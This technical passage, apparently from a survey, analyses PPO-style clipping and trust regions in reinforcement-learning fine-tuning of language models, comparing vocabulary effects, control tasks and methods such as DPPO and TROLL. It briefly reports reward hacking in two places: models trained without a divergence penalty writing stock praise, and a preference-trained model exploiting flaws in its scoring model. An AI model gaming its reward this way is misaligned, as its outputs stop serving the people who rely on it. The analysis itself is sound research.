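$$\delta\log\frac{\delta}{q_{\min}}$$

where δ is the dropped probability and q_min is the smallest probability that any token has in the old distribution. For δ = 0.00001, and with the smallest normal number in single-precision arithmetic as q_min, this is about 0.0008, less than a sixtieth of their KL limit of 0.05. But the theorem assumes that the old and new distributions have the same likeliest tokens and the same total probability outside them. It therefore covers reshuffling inside a tail of fixed size and leaves out a tail that grows.

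### The theory that large vocabularies destabilize training

Before the recent work on clipping, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) noted in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* that GPT-2 and T5 had vocabularies of about 50,000 and 32,000 tokens, far more actions than most discrete-action reinforcement-learning algorithms were designed to handle. They hypothesized that having so many actions was a core cause of unstable training.

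Ramamurthy and colleagues' remedy, natural language policy optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it only every few iterations. At each state, the mask keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability under this copy exceeds a threshold p, usually 0.9, and sets the policy's probability for every other token to zero before sampling. The update uses PPO's ordinary clipped objective, and the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, which they also used with PPO.

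In one test, they trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. Averaged over five random seeds, PPO scored 0.602 (standard deviation 0.012) and NLPO scored 0.611 (standard deviation 0.023), a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, was 33.8 for both. Across a benchmark of seven text tasks, NLPO generally did better than PPO.

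A separate sweep over the threshold is a more direct test of the hypothesis, since a lower p leaves fewer actions:

| Threshold p | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.579 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.588 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 32.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.619 | 32.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.637 | 32.7 |

The tightest masks had the lowest scores, with almost the same perplexity, which suggests that the number of actions wasn't the main problem. Removing the penalty for diverging from the original model had a far larger effect than the mask. Without the penalty, sentiment rose to 0.838 for PPO and 0.858 for NLPO, but perplexity rose above 41 for both. The models learned to write stock praise whatever the review was about, even when a mask removed most of the vocabulary.

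The comparison also didn't include PPO sampling from all 50,000 tokens, because Ramamurthy and colleagues restricted every method in the movie-review test to the 50 most likely tokens. They credited NLPO's better results mainly to the extra constraint from the older copy of the policy. That explanation is about staying close to a recent policy, so it would apply to a small vocabulary too. The mask doesn't keep the logits of the tokens it removes close to the older policy's. Those logits still change with every update, and because the policy can't sample the tokens, no reward corrects them until a refreshed mask allows them again.

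Qi and colleagues revived a version of the hypothesis in 2026. They argue that large vocabularies make training less stable and less efficient because low-probability tokens make up a substantial part of a long-tailed distribution. Their data suggest a narrower explanation. In a Qwen3-1.7B run, clipping mostly affected tokens with old probabilities below 0.15, often at high-entropy positions. A token with probability 0.1 at an uncertain position is one of the likelier alternatives, well inside the top 20, and a model with a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens would have such alternatives too.

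They also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a run with Qwen3-4B. The list is mostly common words, digits and mathematical symbols, along with words such as "Wait" and "Since" that begin a new step. This shows that clipping often acts on the model's everyday vocabulary, but it doesn't show that rare tokens are unimportant, because a ranking by frequency favors common ones.

The evidence is therefore against the simple hypothesis that more entries in the softmax make training less stable. The trust region depends on how many tokens share the probability at a state, and at most states only a few do. A large vocabulary still allows exceptions, because probability can end up on any of 151,936 tokens.

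### The same text in different tokens

If the token set affected PPO only through how the model spreads its probability, rewriting a response in other tokens should barely change what PPO learns from it. Dong and Qin (2026) tested this in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) A vocabulary usually offers several ways to write the same string. For example, Qwen2.5 can write "The" as one token or as "T" followed by "he". Dong and Qin split some tokens in a batch of responses in two, leaving the text, rewards and advantages unchanged.

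Training on three-digit addition, they computed three updates from the same checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using the original tokens, the split tokens and a different batch. They divided the distance between each pair of updates by the pair's average length. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch did. This ratio rose from 0.475 when they split 3% of tokens to 0.945 when they split a third, and it rose with the share of split tokens in all four models tested. The shifts from splitting also pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they wouldn't cancel out over many updates.

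Part of this effect probably arises because the model gives many whole tokens a probability near 1, so they produce almost no gradient. It rarely writes "The" as "T" followed by "he", so it gives such pieces low probability. Splitting a token can therefore turn a near-certain position into one with a large gradient.

Clipping didn't remove the dependence. Dong and Qin compared five objectives, including GRPO's clipped one, by the normalized distance between the original and split updates, where 0 means identical updates and 1.41 means perpendicular updates of equal length. When they trained all the model's weights, the distance was 0.870 for the clipped objective and 0.697 for a plain one with neither ratios nor clipping. These numbers don't show that clipping makes the dependence worse, because the two objectives also weight long responses differently and clipping can't act on the first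 of the four steps in each update.

They also proved that no reweighting of gradient steps can remove the dependence in a simple model with free logits. Take the four strings *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, and suppose the policy samples *ab*. A coarse vocabulary has one token per string, so one softmax covers all four. A fine vocabulary has one token per letter, with one softmax for the first letter and a separate one for the second letter after each possible first. With the coarse vocabulary, a gradient step changes the balance between the two unsampled strings that begin with *b*:

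$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)}=\lambda\,\big(\pi(bb)-\pi(ba)\big)$$

This is the earlier formula for two unsampled tokens. With the fine vocabulary, the step doesn't change the softmax that follows *b*, so the ratio of *ba* to *bb* stays the same. If *ba* has probability 0.5 and *bb* has 0.1, a coarse step with λ = 0.2 lowers their ratio from 5 to about 4.6, while a fine step of any size leaves it at 5. Clipping changes only the size of each step, λ. So unless *ba* and *bb* are equally likely, the two vocabularies give the same new probabilities only if every step is zero.

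PPO also clips each token's ratio separately, so the probability of the same text has more room to change when the tokenizer splits it into more tokens. At ε = 0.2, a one-token word can become 1.2 times as likely before PPO stops rewarding the increase. If the word is split into two tokens, each can reach 1.2, so the word can become 1.44 times as likely. For decreases, the limit falls from 0.8 to 0.64 times the old probability.

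Dong and Qin's experiment doesn't test whether a larger vocabulary makes training less stable, because the original and split responses both use the model's full vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a different vocabulary from the three Qwen models, had the lowest ratios, but it also differs from them in other ways, so this result doesn't show that vocabulary was the cause.

The practical effect is also uncertain. Some training software stores responses as text and converts them back into tokens, which can accidentally change the tokens. When Dong and Qin imitated this, at most 0.08% of tokens changed, far fewer than the 3% in their mildest test. They also trained on fixed sets of school mathematics responses with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to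 3.8.

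## Comparison with low-dimensional control

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where the policy has few choices at each state. Qi and colleagues write that testing one sampled ratio "may suffice" in such environments but fails for language models. One sampled ratio still leaves room for very large shifts in a robot's policy, but a few more samples help more there than they do in a language model.

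### One sample and a Gaussian policy

A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as the force to apply at each joint. PPO and TRPO normally draw each number from a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from a neural network, as *Beyond Distributions* (2025) describes. If an update shifts the mean for one joint by 2σ and leaves the standard deviation σ fixed, an action midway between the old and new means has the same density under both policies, so its ratio is exactly 1. Yet the TV between the policies is 0.68 and the KL divergence is 2, which is 200 times the limit TRPO used on robots.

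For a shift of d standard deviations and an action x standard deviations from the old mean, with Φ the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas are

$$\log r=d\left(x-\tfrac d2\right),\qquad D_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{|d|}2\right)-1,\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac{d^2}{2}$$

For the action at x = 1, the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2 when d is between −0.20 and 0.20 or between 1.80 and 2.20. In between, it climbs to 1.65. Training that moves the mean in small steps would therefore have to push the ratio out of range to reach the second interval, and this sample's gradient vanishes at d = 0.20, where the TV is only 0.08. A token distribution has no such barrier. In the toy model, probability can move from *guess* to *expand* in steps of any size while the ratio of *factor* stays at 1.

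The barrier disappears once the robot has two joints. If both joints have the same spread, the density of an action depends only on its distance from the mean, so the mean can move along a circle around the sampled action while the ratio stays at exactly 1. The simulated humanoid in a standard set of control benchmarks has 17 action dimensions, so a typical sample lies about 4.1σ from the mean. The mean could move to the opposite side of the sample, 8.2σ from where it started, where the old and new policies would hardly overlap.

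A batch of samples would usually reveal such a shift. Moving a Gaussian changes its density almost everywhere, so after a shift of 2σ in one dimension, only about 5% of draws from the old policy would have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. An update to a token distribution can leave the ratio unchanged for most draws. If *factor* had a probability of 0.9, an update that only rearranged probability among the other tokens would leave the ratio at 1 in 90% of draws, though it could move at most a tenth of the total probability.

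These examples keep the spread fixed. Wang and colleagues proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that if an update can also change the spread, the KL divergence has no upper bound, even for one joint.

Clipping can also fail in practice with one action dimension. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) describes a task with a single reward peak near an action of −0.9 and pure noise as the reward outside the interval from −1.0 to −0.8. PPO's Gaussian policy quickly moved to the peak and narrowed, but after about ten iterations it drifted away and the reward fell.

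As a Gaussian policy narrows, each gradient step moves its mean further. The step is proportional to the action's distance from the mean divided by the variance, so for an action one σ from the mean, halving σ doubles the shift and makes it four times as large in units of the new σ. Clipping doesn't limit the size of a single step, and a narrow policy that has left the peak is very unlikely to find it again. A softmax is safer in this respect because one gradient step changes no logit by more than λ, the product of the step size, the advantage and the ratio.

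Hsu and colleagues argue that this failure is hidden on common control benchmarks because actions are limited to a fixed range, rewards mostly change smoothly, and many PPO implementations use the same action variance in every state, which keeps it from shrinking quickly. PPO's good record in control is therefore partly due to the tasks and implementations. Even the sampled ratios often leave the clip range in control tasks, and Xie and colleagues cite values as high as 40 on some of them.

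### How much a second sample adds

With a fixed spread, the logarithm of the ratio is a straight line in the action, and its slope is the shift of the mean. Two samples at the same state are enough to limit that slope. If they lie a distance of g standard deviations apart and both ratios are between 0.8 and 1.2, then

$$|d|\ \le\ \frac{\log 1.2-\log 0.8}{g}\approx\frac{0.405}{g}$$

For two samples one σ apart, the mean can shift by at most about 0.41σ, and the TV is at most 0.16. Nearly half of all pairs of draws from a Gaussian are at least that far apart. Sixteen draws typically span about 3.5σ, which tightens the limit further:

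| Samples at one state, all with ratios in range | Largest shift of the mean | Largest TV | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at the old mean | 0.67σ | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| One, 1σ from the old mean | 2.20σ | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| Two, 1σ apart | 0.41σ | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Sixteen, spanning 3.5σ | 0.12σ | 0.05 | 0.007 |

With sixteen samples, the limit on total variation distance is 0.05, half of what it would be if clipping kept the ratio of every action in range. The samples also constrain the actions between and around them because the mean alone determines the density of every action.

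Tokens have no such link. The ratios of two sampled tokens limit the probability of a third only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. If *guess* were split into two tokens, *guess* and *graph*, with a probability of 0.1 each, an update could move all the probability from one to the other while the ratios of *factor* and *expand* stayed at exactly 1. Sampling more tokens at the same state helps only by covering more of the probability.

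If the spread can also change at each state, two samples are no longer enough to constrain a Gaussian policy. Suppose the old policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the samples are −0.5 and 0.5. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.31 has the same density as the old one at both points, so both ratios are 1, but the TV is 0.51 and the KL divergence is 3.5. The log-ratio is now a parabola, which takes three points to limit. By the same argument, an action with D dimensions, each with its own mean and spread, takes 2D + 1 samples in general position, or 35 for the humanoid.

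No control batch contains 35 draws at exactly the same state. But the standard Gaussian policy in *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (Tang and Agrawal, 2019) has one spread per action dimension, shared by all states. Every sample in the batch therefore helps to limit the spread, and only the means can change separately at each state.

### Free parameters at each state

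The number of samples needed grows with the number of quantities an update can change independently at one state. A Gaussian has about two per action dimension, the mean and the spread, or one if all states share the spread. A softmax over V actions has V − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1.

| Policy | Possible actions | Free parameters per state |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian humanoid, 17 dimensions | continuous | 34, or 17 with a shared spread |
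| Atari game | at most 18 | at most 17 |
| Humanoid with 11 bins per dimension | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | 170 |
| Qwen3 next token | 151,936 | 151,935 |

The last number overstates how freely a language model's distribution can change. The model computes all its logits from one hidden vector, which has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B. If the weights of the last layer stayed fixed, an update could change the logits at a state only by changing those 4,096 numbers. In principle, holding the ratios of 4,097 suitably varied tokens near 1 would then limit the whole distribution, as 35 samples do for the humanoid. But most states get only one sampled token, which supplies one of these constraints.

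Every update can also change the last layer, which has more than 600 million weights in Qwen3-8B. These weights resemble the shared spread of a Gaussian policy in that all states use them and samples from every state constrain them.

### Robots with discrete actions

Discretized control is a useful middle case because the robot's policy uses softmaxes, as a language model's does. Tang and Agrawal divided the range of each action dimension into 7, 11 or 15 equally spaced bins, with a separate softmax for each dimension. With 11 bins and 17 dimensions, the humanoid can choose from about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations of bins, trillions of times the size of a language model's vocabulary. But its action distribution in each state has only 170 free parameters, all computed from a hidden layer of 64 units.

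PPO's clip is looser here than for a language model. It applies to a single ratio for the joint action, the product of the ratios for the 17 separate dimensions, whereas a language model that wrote 17 tokens would have 17 ratios to clip. If one dimension's sampled bin becomes 1.5 times as likely and another's becomes two-thirds as likely, the changes cancel in the joint ratio.

PPO nevertheless did well with these discretized policies, especially on the harder tasks. On one humanoid benchmark, the average score over the last training iterations was 5,119 with bins and 3,905 with a Gaussian. On a simulated cheetah, it was 4,824 with bins and 1,598 with a Gaussian, but on the four-legged "ant" the Gaussian scored higher, 4,445 to 3,256. Tang and Agrawal also trained the discretized policies with TRPO, whose KL limit covers every action. PPO scored higher than TRPO on all six tasks for which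 they report both algorithms.

This is good evidence that limiting only the sampled action can be enough for control, even when the number of possible actions is enormous and the ratio covers them only jointly. However, PPO and TRPO differ in more than how they limit an update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

Performance was best with 7 to 15 bins per dimension and declined beyond that, which Tang and Agrawal attribute partly to noisier gradient estimates. They improved results further on many tasks by replacing the plain softmax with an ordinal one, whose logits build up in the order of the bins, so that rewarding one bin also affects its neighbors. The ordinal policy raised the humanoid score from 5,119 to 6,018 with the same number of parameters, so the gain came from the link between neighboring actions, which relies on a natural order that a vocabulary doesn't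 have.

In a separate experiment, Hsu and colleagues found that clipping failed steadily more often as the number of actions rose from 10 to 100. Their task had a single state, in which half the actions earned nothing, almost all the others earned about 0.5, and one earned 1. With 100 actions, PPO got stuck on a mediocre action in about half of its runs. When a batch doesn't include the best action, clipping still lets the probability of each sampled mediocre action grow by a factor of 1 + ε. The best action then loses probability and is less likely to appear in the next batch.

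Even with the learning rate reduced by a factor of 100, 15% of the 100-action runs got stuck. Replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one, which covers every action, solved the task in all 20 runs. These results, with only 100 actions, are the clearest support for the view that clipping works poorly when there are many actions.

The size of the effect depends on how evenly the policy spreads its probability. If 100 actions are equally likely, 64 draws miss the best one 53% of the time, but with 10 equally likely actions they almost never miss it. A pretrained language model rarely gives 100 tokens nearly equal probability, so most of its positions are more like the 10-action case. The 100-action case is most like the uncertain positions where a good token starts out rare.

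### Learning rates, passes over the data and similar states

Language-model training takes far fewer gradient steps on each batch than control does. The 2017 PPO paper trained on robot tasks with ten passes over each batch of 2,048 time steps, in minibatches of 64, or 320 gradient steps. Qi and colleagues took four in their stability tests. Ratios have much less time to drift in four steps, so clipping has less effect.

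Learning rates are also much lower for language models. The PPO paper used 3 × 10⁻⁴ for robots, and Tang and Agrawal sampled rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ in a sensitivity test. Li, Liu and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ for language models. Qi and colleagues used the same rate, but raised it to 10⁻⁵ when they trained only a small set of added weights.

A learning rate 300 times lower doesn't make the shift 300 times smaller, because the usual optimizers rescale gradients so that the learning rate roughly sets how far each weight moves, and many small changes can add up in one logit. A Gaussian humanoid policy with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 29,000 weights, while the largest model Qi and colleagues trained has about 30 billion. In their stability tests, methods that didn't limit how far the policy moved eventually collapsed, despite the small learning rates typical of language models.

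Similar states recur more often in control than in language modeling, which helps clipping constrain the policy. A walking robot passes through nearly the same posture at every stride, and a small network outputs nearly the same mean action each time. Actions sampled in similar states therefore work much like repeated samples from one state, and a few of them limit how far the mean can shift. The effect weakens as the number of dimensions grows, since limiting a 17-dimensional mean takes at least 18 samples whose differences span all 17 dimensions.

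Similar states also recur in language model training, but the extra samples constrain the policy less than they do in low-dimensional control. At the half of positions where the model is nearly certain, a second sample almost always repeats the first. At uncertain positions, a second sample often gives a different token, but clipping that token's ratio doesn't limit the probabilities of tokens that were in neither sample. Similar text can also have different next-token distributions, since changing one digit in a sum can change which digit should come next.

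### Vocabulary or response length

With ε = 0.2, clipping the ratio of every token in the vocabulary would cap the TV at 0.1 and the KL at about 0.02. *EPIC* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) gives the KL figure as ε²/2. Whether these caps are enough to guarantee improvement depends on how many tokens the model writes.

With ξ the largest absolute reward, J the expected reward and L′ the forecast gain, the two bounds by Qi and colleagues for responses of T tokens are

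$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-4\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s_t)\Big]$$

The proof starts from an exact expression for the error in the forecast. At each position t, this expression multiplies the change in the current token's ratio by the change in the probability of everything that follows. The average of |r − 1| is twice the TV at that position, and the change in what follows is at most twice the sum of the TVs at the remaining T − t positions. Bounding each TV by the maximum TV shows that position t contributes at most 4ξ(T − t) times the square of that maximum. Adding up T − t over all positions gives T(T − 1)/2.

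The bound with the summed TV comes from the same expression. The TV between two distributions over continuations can't exceed 1, so the proof replaces the continuation factor with 1. This avoids growth with T², but the penalty is still a total over the response. Although Qi and colleagues call the sum an average, *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that it isn't divided by the response length. A TV of 0.001 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a penalty of 4ξ.

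For a 1,000-token response, the penalty based on the largest TV at any state is 1,998,000ξ times the square of that TV. This exceeds the maximum reward unless the TV is below about 0.0007 at every state. If clipping kept every token's ratio in range, the TV could be at most 0.1, and at that value the penalty would be nearly 20,000 times the maximum reward. With a TV of 0.1, the penalty would be below the maximum reward only for responses of seven tokens or fewer.

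For a typical update, the limit on the largest TV is even lower than 0.0007. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the forecast is one more correct answer per hundred, the penalty stays below that gain only when the largest TV is under 0.00007.

TRPO's discounted bound for control has the same form. In a version that Qi and colleagues quote, the penalty is half as large: 2ξγ/(1 − γ)² times the square of the largest TV, where ξ is now the largest absolute advantage. At γ = 0.99, a common choice in control, the factor multiplying ξ is 19,800. The forecast gain can't exceed 2ξ/(1 − γ) times the largest TV, so this bound can guarantee an improvement only if the TV is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.01. For a language model, the matching condition is a TV below 1/(T − 1), so control with γ = 0.99 has the same TV limit as generating 100 tokens.

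| Setting | Largest TV that can still guarantee an improvement | How far this is below the 0.1 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Control, γ = 0.99 | 0.010 | 10 times |
| Response of 1,000 tokens | 0.001 | 100 times |
| Response of 16,384 tokens | 0.00006 | about 1,600 times |

The guarantee is therefore loose in control too. TRPO's experimental KL limit of 0.01 allows a TV of up to 0.07, seven times the value in the table. Li, Liu and colleagues call the classical bounds acceptable for control tasks of about 100 steps. In their example, the KL is 0.0001 at every state and the maximum reward is 1. The bound at 100 steps is then 0.99, which is barely informative. At TRPO's KL limit, the bound would be 99.

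One badly changed state can raise the penalty in the control bound even when the average TV over states replaces the largest. In the version that Xie and colleagues use, the penalty also depends on ξ, the largest expected advantage of the new policy at any state, and ξ can be as large as the biggest shift allows.

Li, Liu and colleagues found bounds that grow more slowly with length. The classical argument assumes that the two policies' distributions over states can drift apart by the largest TV at each token, so the drift grows in proportion to the number of tokens. They track the KL divergence instead. KL adds up along a response, and TV is at most the square root of half the KL, so the drift grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. For a largest KL of δ, with δ no more than 2/T, the error is then at most

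$$\tfrac43\,T^{3/2}\,\delta$$

For 1,000 tokens, the new bound stays below a maximum reward of 1 if the KL at every state is under 0.000024. The corresponding classical bound, T(T − 1)δ, requires a KL under about 0.000001. The new limit is 24 times larger, but it is still about 400 times smaller than TRPO's limit and 800 times smaller than the cap from clipping every token.

Another of their bounds grows only linearly with T. It replaces the accumulated drift with a single divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole responses, so it is tightest when only a few tokens change. Mao and colleagues tighten the T² bound by also limiting the average TV over each prefix of the response. If that average is at most a tenth of the per-token limit, the penalty falls to a tenth of its original size. With a per-token limit of 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the reduced penalty would still be about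 2,000 times the maximum reward.

None of these bounds contains the vocabulary size, which affects them only through the TV or KL that an update causes. Because TV never exceeds 1, extending the clip from the sampled token to every token can reduce the largest TV by at most a factor of ten, and so the T² penalty by at most a factor of 100. Increasing T from 100 to 16,384 tokens multiplies the same penalty by about 27,000.

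A large vocabulary even reduces the number of steps in a response, because each token covers more text. If a model wrote the same responses one character at a time, it would have a few hundred possible actions instead of 151,936, but it would take about four times as many steps, since a token is about four characters long. The same change in the text would produce the same total KL along a response. If the KL is spread evenly over the steps, T(T − 1)δ is about T times that total, so the penalty would be about four times as large.

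Ratios that stay in range can also compound along a response. If every sampled token's ratio were 1.01, far inside the clip range, the probability of a 1,000-token response would rise about 21,000-fold. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore clip, at each token, the geometric mean of the ratios of all tokens so far. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on responses from outdated versions of the policy scored 6.5 percentage points higher on mathematics than one trained with GSPO, which clips a single ratio for each response.

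Among recently released models, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip each token separately, according to Li, Wu and colleagues. These methods handle length differently, but they all use only the sampled tokens' probabilities, so they leave the rest of the vocabulary equally unconstrained.

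## What happened when the constraint covered more of the vocabulary

Three methods compare more of the next-token distribution than PPO's ratio does. Qi and colleagues built DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), Becker and colleagues built TROLL, and Li, Liu and colleagues built Trust Region Masking. The methods differ in how many probabilities they compare at a state and in what they do when the change is too large:

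| Method | Probabilities compared at a state | Response to a change over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's clip | the sampled token's | removes that token's gradient |
| DPPO, binary | the sampled token's, and all others as one sum | removes that token's gradient |
| DPPO, top-20 | the sampled token's, the 20 likeliest, and the rest as one sum | removes that token's gradient |
| TROLL | the sampled token's and up to 64 of the likeliest | replaces the distribution with a nearby one inside the limit |
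| Trust Region Masking | the whole vocabulary's | drops the whole response |

If movement among unsampled tokens often harmed training, the methods that compare more probabilities should train better, other things being equal.

### DPPO's mask

For each sampled token, DPPO decides whether to use the token's gradient:

1. Compute the token's ratio r and its advantage. If the gradient would move the ratio back toward 1, keep it.
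2. If the gradient would move the ratio further from 1, compute a divergence D between the old and new distributions at that state.
3. If D is above a threshold δ, set the gradient to zero. Otherwise, keep it at full strength.

PPO's clip follows the same steps with |r − 1| in place of D. D is either a binary divergence or a top-K divergence. The TV version of the binary divergence is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, |π − μ|. For the top-K divergence, Qi and colleagues used K = 20 because vLLM, the software that generated their responses, returns at most 20 candidates per token.

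The severe toy update cut the probability of *guess* to one in a million, but the binary KL for *factor* is only 0.005, far below the limit of 0.05, so the binary mask keeps the gradient for *factor*. The top-20 KL covers all three tokens and is about 2.3, so the top-20 mask removes that gradient. Removing it does not restore *guess*, and it blocks a further rise in *factor* that would lower the KL.

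The binary mask can allow larger changes than ratio clipping. Qi, Zhou and Lee write the TV version as PPO's clip with the range δ/μ in place of ε. In most of their larger experiments, they set δ to 0.2 and compared DPPO with a GRPO baseline that clipped at 0.8 and 1.27. GRPO stopped pushing a penalized token down once it had lost a fifth of its old probability, whereas DPPO stopped only after a drop of 0.2 in absolute probability, which is always at least as large. A rewarded token with an old probability of 0.1 could climb to 0.3 under DPPO but only to 0.127 under GRPO. The TV mask even allows a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, their own example of what clipping misses, because the change is only 0.19. The KL version blocks that fall, which has a binary KL of 0.18.

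At these settings, the TV version mostly loosened the limit on sampled tokens, so its gains over GRPO can't come from covering more of the vocabulary. Qi and colleagues also found that a model learned faster when the limit on sampled tokens was loosened. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary clipping but removed the clip for tokens with old probabilities below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower limits for those tokens worked best. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain, while removing only the lower limit gave a fast start, but the reward later dropped as the policy lost its randomness.

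### Which updates caused the collapse

The stability tests used 1,460 problems from the MATH dataset that the starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, could already solve some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore reach nearly 100% accuracy on them, and failure to do so suggests a problem with the optimization rather than a lack of ability.

Without a limit on policy change, the mismatch between the generating and training software grew until the reward collapsed. Both binary versions of DPPO kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect rewards. MiniRL, a clipping method, also collapsed. It measured ratios against old probabilities recomputed by the training software, not those used by the generating software. DPPO collapsed too when Qi and colleagues made the same switch, so the choice of reference probabilities alone could cause a collapse.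 Skipping the recomputation also cuts training costs by about 25%.

Qi and colleagues stabilized the unlimited method with the weakest mask that would work. The mask blocked gradients only from penalized tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, so they traced the collapse to those tokens. The method still eventually collapsed when they raised the threshold to 0.8 or used recomputed probabilities to measure the fall.

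This is the strongest evidence that changes in the unsampled tokens' probabilities didn't cause these runs to fail. The successful mask set no limit on rising tokens or on how the unsampled tokens divided their probability, yet training stayed stable. The test is weaker evidence for replacing the clip with a divergence, because a token whose probability falls by at least 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would therefore also have blocked every gradient the mask blocked, provided the ratio used the generating software's probabilities.

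Qi, Zhou and Lee later reran the test with a critic and one response per problem. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, while DPPO stayed stable. But DPPO also became unstable when they lowered the setting λ from 1 to 0.99, which mixes the critic's predictions into the advantages. They stabilized it by keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards. This instability came from wrong advantages, which a better divergence estimate wouldn't have fixed.

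### The binary mask against the top-20 mask

In five larger mathematics experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher accuracy. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. All of these runs used the binary forms.

Qi and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments, on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with top-20 masks for both TV and KL. The top-20 masks scored about the same as the binary masks on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and all four versions clearly beat the baselines. A top-20 mask detects nearly all the probability that moves among the likely alternatives, which a binary mask misses entirely. If such movement had been a common cause of failure, and blocking the sampled token's gradient had been a good remedy, the top-20 masks should have scored higher than the binary ones.

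The tie may also have occurred because performance barely depended on the threshold. In a separate test on the same model, binary TV masks performed comparably with thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20. If the top-20 TV were twice the binary TV at every state, a top-20 mask with a threshold of 0.2 would act like a binary mask with a threshold of 0.1, which is still in that range. So the ablation could have missed fairly large changes in the probabilities of unsampled tokens. It also covers only one model and one task, and Qi and colleagues didn't report how far apart the binary and top-20 divergences were.

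The binary mask uses the least information about the distribution when the sampled token is unlikely. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that 7.8% of the sampled tokens in responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less under the old policy. At those states, the merged category holds at least 99% of the old policy's probability, and the mask doesn't account for how that probability is divided among the tokens in it.

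Preference training, where a second model scores open-ended responses, gave DPPO a larger advantage. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a set of general requests called UltraFeedback, using the binary TV mask. After 150 steps, the average reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. They then tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each response with one from a reference model:

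| Model | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO, binary TV | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

By step 450 the rewards had grown to 70.3 and 45.2, but the AlpacaEval scores were lower than at step 150. The model had started to exploit flaws in the scoring model. A limit on each round of training doesn't bound the total change over hundreds of rounds. This comparison also had no top-20 version, so it doesn't test whether covering more tokens helps.

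### TROLL's projection

DPPO uses its divergence only to keep or remove a gradient. TROLL computes a whole corrected distribution. Wherever the new policy π has moved too far from the old policy μ, TROLL searches for the distribution q that is closest to π while staying within a KL limit ε of μ:

$$\min_q\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mu)\le\varepsilon$$

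The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two policies,

$$q(y)\ \propto\ \mu(y)^{1-w}\,\pi(y)^{w}$$

where w lies between 0 (the old policy) and 1 (the new one). A one-dimensional numerical search finds the largest w that respects the limit. In the severe toy update, with ε = 0.05, w is about 0.08. The projected probabilities of *factor*, *expand* and *guess* are about 0.566, 0.348 and 0.085. The projection has restored *guess* from one in a million to 0.085, although the old policy never sampled it.

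TROLL replaces π with q in the ratio that multiplies the advantage and passes gradients back through the projection, so a token over the limit still has a learning signal. It also adds the KL divergence from π to q as a penalty, which pulls π toward q. This penalty acts on every token TROLL tracks, so it can push an unsampled token's probability back up.

TROLL limits the KL divergence with the new distribution first, the reverse of the order in TRPO. In this order, KL grows without bound when a token that had almost no probability gains some, but it stays small when a rare token vanishes. For the severe toy update, KL is 0.23 in this order and 2.3 in TRPO's. If an update erased an entire tail holding 0.01 of the probability and rescaled everything else, KL would be about 0.01, which is within the limit, so TROLL would not change the update.

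Becker and colleagues trained two models on the DAPO mathematics problems, combining clipping or TROLL with five ways of estimating advantages and scaling the loss. These are the accuracies on seven other mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 55.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
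| Dr. GRPO | 54.9 | 54.6 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
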